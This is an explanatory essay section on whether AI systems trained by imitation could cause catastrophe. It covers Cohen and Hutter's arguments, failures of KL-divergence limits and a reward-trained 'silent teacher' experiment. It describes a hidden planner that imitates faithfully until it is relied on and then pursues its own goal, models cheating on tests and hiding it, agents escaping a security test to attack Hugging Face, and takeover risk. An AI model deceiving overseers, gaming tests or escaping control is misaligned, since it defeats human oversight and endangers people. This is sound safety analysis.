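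## Whether an imitator could itself cause a catastrophe

The seventh premise is that a system that imitates people will not pursue harmful ends of its own. Even if this premise is false, a system that imitates triage experts could do only limited damage if all it can do is choose coloured bands. But people have also raised the idea of imitating experts in military command, and a system that directs troops or aircraft could do much more harm. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control away from people and perhaps kill everyone.

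### Why imitation might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which is unlikely for an advanced imitator because it should imitate people well.

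The argument is that better imitation training makes a system harder to tell apart from a person, while better reward training makes it more successful at getting reward by whatever means work. Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently capable system that plans far ahead for reward could plausibly make extinction likely. They want regulators to restrict such systems without putting the same burden on imitators.

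Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. One is that a system that prefers simple explanations might learn from human examples to "achieve the goal as well as possible", because that is a shorter instruction than "achieve the goal as a human would". The best possible way might involve seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to seize power would be clever enough to notice that people do not plan like that.

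Another argument that an imitator could cause a catastrophe is that a language model might begin a story about a superintelligent machine and then act it out. One reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of an author would not produce a plan that works. This reply is weaker if the imitator can outdo the people it learned from, as some chess-playing models have done.

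Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a stranger argument, which he thinks may be correct. A predictor that considers a very wide range of explanations would have to include the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are feeding it realistic human data and will insert a false prediction when that serves their aims. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same data always have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve such beings.

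### A planner inside the imitator

Most of the six arguments share the idea that a subroutine, one part of the imitator's program, could take over the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goal. If engineers train a very powerful imitator of a military commander, it probably needs a part that can plan in order to predict the commander's plans. That part has a goal, even if only to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so a sufficiently capable planner might try to gain control over people.

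In the most worrying version, the planner works out that it is in training and that engineers will alter it if the copy imitates badly. It makes the copy imitate the commander perfectly until the army relies on it, then pursues its own goal. Tests before that point would find nothing wrong. This version adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, although Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples were about agents trained with rewards.

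Cohen and Hutter make three main replies. The first is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the copy predicts which emails the commander would send to order supplies, some part of it may work out the whole plan, but no supplies arrive unless something sends the emails.

The second reply concerns what the planner would believe about the effects of its choices. In training, its choices have only affected a calculation that ends when the copy makes its prediction. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that they affect nothing else. The planner may know a great deal about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But to plan a takeover, it would also need a theory of how its choices affect the outside world, which it has never seen happen.

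Finally, Cohen and Hutter argue that training should gradually remove such a planner. While the planner waits for its chance, all it does is avoid interfering with the part of the network that imitates the commander. Training keeps adjusting the network's numbers to improve its predictions, so it should gradually repurpose the numbers that make up the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network, and the two parts might overlap.

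These replies seem strongest for a system that only predicts recorded decisions. Once an army lets the system give orders and trains the next version on the results, the training records contain many cases in which the system's output changed the world. A planner in the next version would then have some evidence for the more dangerous theory.

### Powers that no person has had

One objection to the main argument is that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to. A reader made this point when Grilo (2024) posted a draft of the paper on a discussion forum. Many people have sought as much power as they could get, and there is no record of what any of them would do with the power to rule everyone. The reader still agreed that imitators are probably safe, but because they would be too weak to take over, not because they would have good motives. That is less reassuring if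 developers keep making them stronger.

The objection weakens the second half of the argument less, because even most tyrants want living subjects. But the second half only rules out extinction. An imitator that seized power and kept everyone alive under its rule could be a fairly good imitation of some historical figures, so it matters a lot whom the engineers choose to copy.

An imitator may also fail in the rare, extreme cases that matter most. Suppose it does something monstrous in one decision in a million. If a thousand instances each make a hundred decisions a day, this will happen about every ten days. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million test decisions without a failure. One abnormal decision might be enough to launch a missile, but a takeover would probably require a long series of them that all served the same end,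 which random failures are unlikely to produce.

Another risk is that a system trained to predict human decisions will start predicting the output of another AI system instead. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, regard pure predictors as relatively safe, but warn that this could happen without anyone realising. An imitator trained on recent text or decisions may be learning partly from AI systems, and Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only the imitation of humans.

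Even perfect imitations of a decent person might be dangerous in large numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, a 2026 blog post, imagines Decker, an economics blogger, enslaved by about ten thousand slow-witted demons. They plan to clone him and a few friends until they have ten million human slaves, and to make the slaves stronger than the demons. The post responds to Decker's view that developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, but the scenario also applies to AI imitators. Although nothing in Decker's past suggests that he would overthrow anyone, the demons would be foolish to rely on that.

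An AI copy of a triage officer might have none of a slave's reasons to revolt. But copying also removes an ordinary check on power, ambitious people's need for others to cooperate. A general who wants to seize the government has to persuade thousands of officers, some of whom will refuse or warn somebody. If every officer is a copy of the general, whatever persuades one will probably persuade them all.

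### Reward training after imitation

When developers add reward training to an imitator, as they do with most leading AI systems, they usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. The standard measure of how far a system has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(*a*) log [π(*a*) / β(*a*)]

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the reward-trained system takes action *a*, and β(*a*) is the probability that the imitator would. If the imitator would take an action with probability 1 in 1,000 and the reward-trained system always takes it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the imitator would never take the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence therefore seems to rule out anything the people being imitated would never do.

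Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why penalizing a system for diverging from an imitator during reward training can fail. The imitator only approximates the people its developers trust, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do. Suppose a triage officer would never abandon a scene full of casualties, but her copy gives this a probability of one in 1,000. Imitation training hardly corrects the mistake, because it adds only −log 0.999, or about 0.001, to the training loss for each decision. Reward training can then make abandonment certain with a divergence of 6.9 from the copy, although the divergence from the officer herself would be infinite.

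The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose nobody has ever recorded the officer's response to a nerve agent. Two rules then fit her records equally well: "decide as she would", and "decide as she would until there is a nerve agent, then do whatever earns the most reward". An imitator that assigns some probability to both rules cannot use the records to rule out the second. It can only give the second a lower probability because that rule takes longer to write down.

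If the extra clause adds Δ bits to the length of the program, the second rule gets at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The reward-trained system can therefore switch to the second rule for a total penalty of about Δ bits, no matter how long it follows that rule. Δ need not be large, because a general instruction to search for the highest reward can be quite short. More records of ordinary bombings would not change this, because they help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

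The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, because it considers every possible program. The proof also shows only that the KL limit permits reward-seeking behaviour. That behaviour is catastrophic only if the best way to get reward is dangerous and the system is clever enough to find it.

#### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues had one copy of Mixtral, an openly available language model, play a teacher and another play a student. The teacher earned reward when a separate program judged that the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. A divergence of 10 is enough to make an outcome certain when it had a one-in-22,000 chance under the original model.

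With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The judging program scored this silence as neutral, and the short turns left room for more of these scores. Silence used up much of the allowance at first, but after a few empty turns the original model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of it. With a limit of 10, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

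Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations from the original model and the reward-trained teacher, it picked the original model's 89% of the time for the limit of 20 and 85% for the limit of 10.

The experiment produced a rude teacher, which is much less serious than a catastrophe, and it did not test whether dangerous ways of getting reward are simple. But the teacher's behaviour became quite unlike a person's while staying within a limit that should have kept it similar to a person's.

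#### Only what the expert might do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual approach, which they call "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The reward-trained system would then have to stay close to the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which asks for help when it is unsure what the expert would do.

Because that imitator always uses the lowest probability among its serious hypotheses, it never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would, as long as the true hypothesis is one of them:

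β_cautious(*a*) ≤ P(the expert chooses *a*)

Since β is in the denominator of the KL formula, a lower β means a higher divergence. A system that stays within the divergence limit from the cautious imitator therefore also stays within that limit from the expert, and it can never do something she would never do.

The cautious imitator is still impractical to run. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse replacing it with a group of ordinary imitators where a catastrophe is possible, because the imitators might all overlook the same possibility. The limit might also make the system perform worse than one with more freedom, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to be "decently superhuman" at best.

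### Cheating for a higher score

By late 2026, there was much evidence that leading models cheat to get higher scores. The security company Gray Swan tested how often they exploit loopholes instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another test, by the Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% to 78%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives examples such as finding a hidden answer key, and links the problem to training that rewards measurable results.

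Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and 11% of the Center's. The rates also don't prove that reward training causes cheating, because people cheat too and models are trained on a lot of text about it. But the differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. Researchers trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst reward tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated often and inventively. On tasks that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling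 it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

Bad examples can also corrupt a model when its training involves no reward. The same post describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. This counts against the seventh premise, because training on examples is a form of imitation. A model that learns a bad habit from an expert might also develop other bad behavior that the expert never showed.

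The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents divided the work among themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

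Christiano, who helped invent the method of rewarding models for answers that people prefer, discussed such behaviour in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, quotes him as saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes only teaches them to hide it better.

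Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and that any number would be a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he hopes they won't. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated 4% within one year and 15% within three. Even the lower figures are alarming from a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. But his warning is about systems that learned to pursue reward, so it is a reason not to apply the seventh premise to those systems and is little evidence about pure imitators.

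### Safety or greater ability

Even if pure imitation is safer, developers may go beyond it because they want systems that do better than people. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes demonstrations as an upper limit on an imitator's performance, and says that exceeding it requires optimising some measure of success. This slightly overstates the limit, since the chess networks outperformed the players they imitated, though by making fewer blunders rather than by inventing new strategies.

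In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) thinks an AI system can do impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. Imitators aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't. A system that searches will use any method that works, so if its goal is to make people happy, it might drug them. Byrnes expects a bad outcome because he thinks imitators can never get far beyond what people have already recorded, and the large rewards for inventing new sciences and industries will lead developers to build systems that search instead.

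Byrnes also claims that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. One reader objected that reward training makes up a growing share of their development. Later events support the reader. According to Infobae, Christiano said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. Models that began by imitating human text can evidently go well beyond it, and such success gives developers a strong reason to use more reward training.

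Imitators have other ways to surpass people. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* suggests running a faithful simulation of a person faster as computers improve. A copy of a good scientist that did a year's work in a week could achieve a great deal without reward training. It would also have more power than any scientist has had, so the objections about untested powers would apply to it.

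An ambulance service has less need to take this risk, because its copy can save many lives by being as good as the officer in places she can't reach. But the service would probably build the copy on a commercial language model that has already had a lot of reward training, and teaching that model to imitate the officer might not remove what it learned earlier. Hacker Opus behaved well on most tasks until it believed it would be graded, so a triage copy might pass ordinary tests and still cheat when a manager sets it a survival-rate target. To rely on the seventh premise, the service would need a model that had never had reward training, which might be less capable.

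For more powerful systems, a small chance of disaster can outweigh a large benefit. Suppose reward training enables a system that runs a country's air defences to save 200 more lives a year than a pure imitator would, but could also lead it to start a war that kills a million people. The expected deaths exceed the lives saved if the chance of such a war is more than one in 5,000 each year. No available test could show that the chance is lower than that. The case for using only imitation is therefore strongest for military systems, but a government that expects its rivals to use reward training will be reluctant to do without it.
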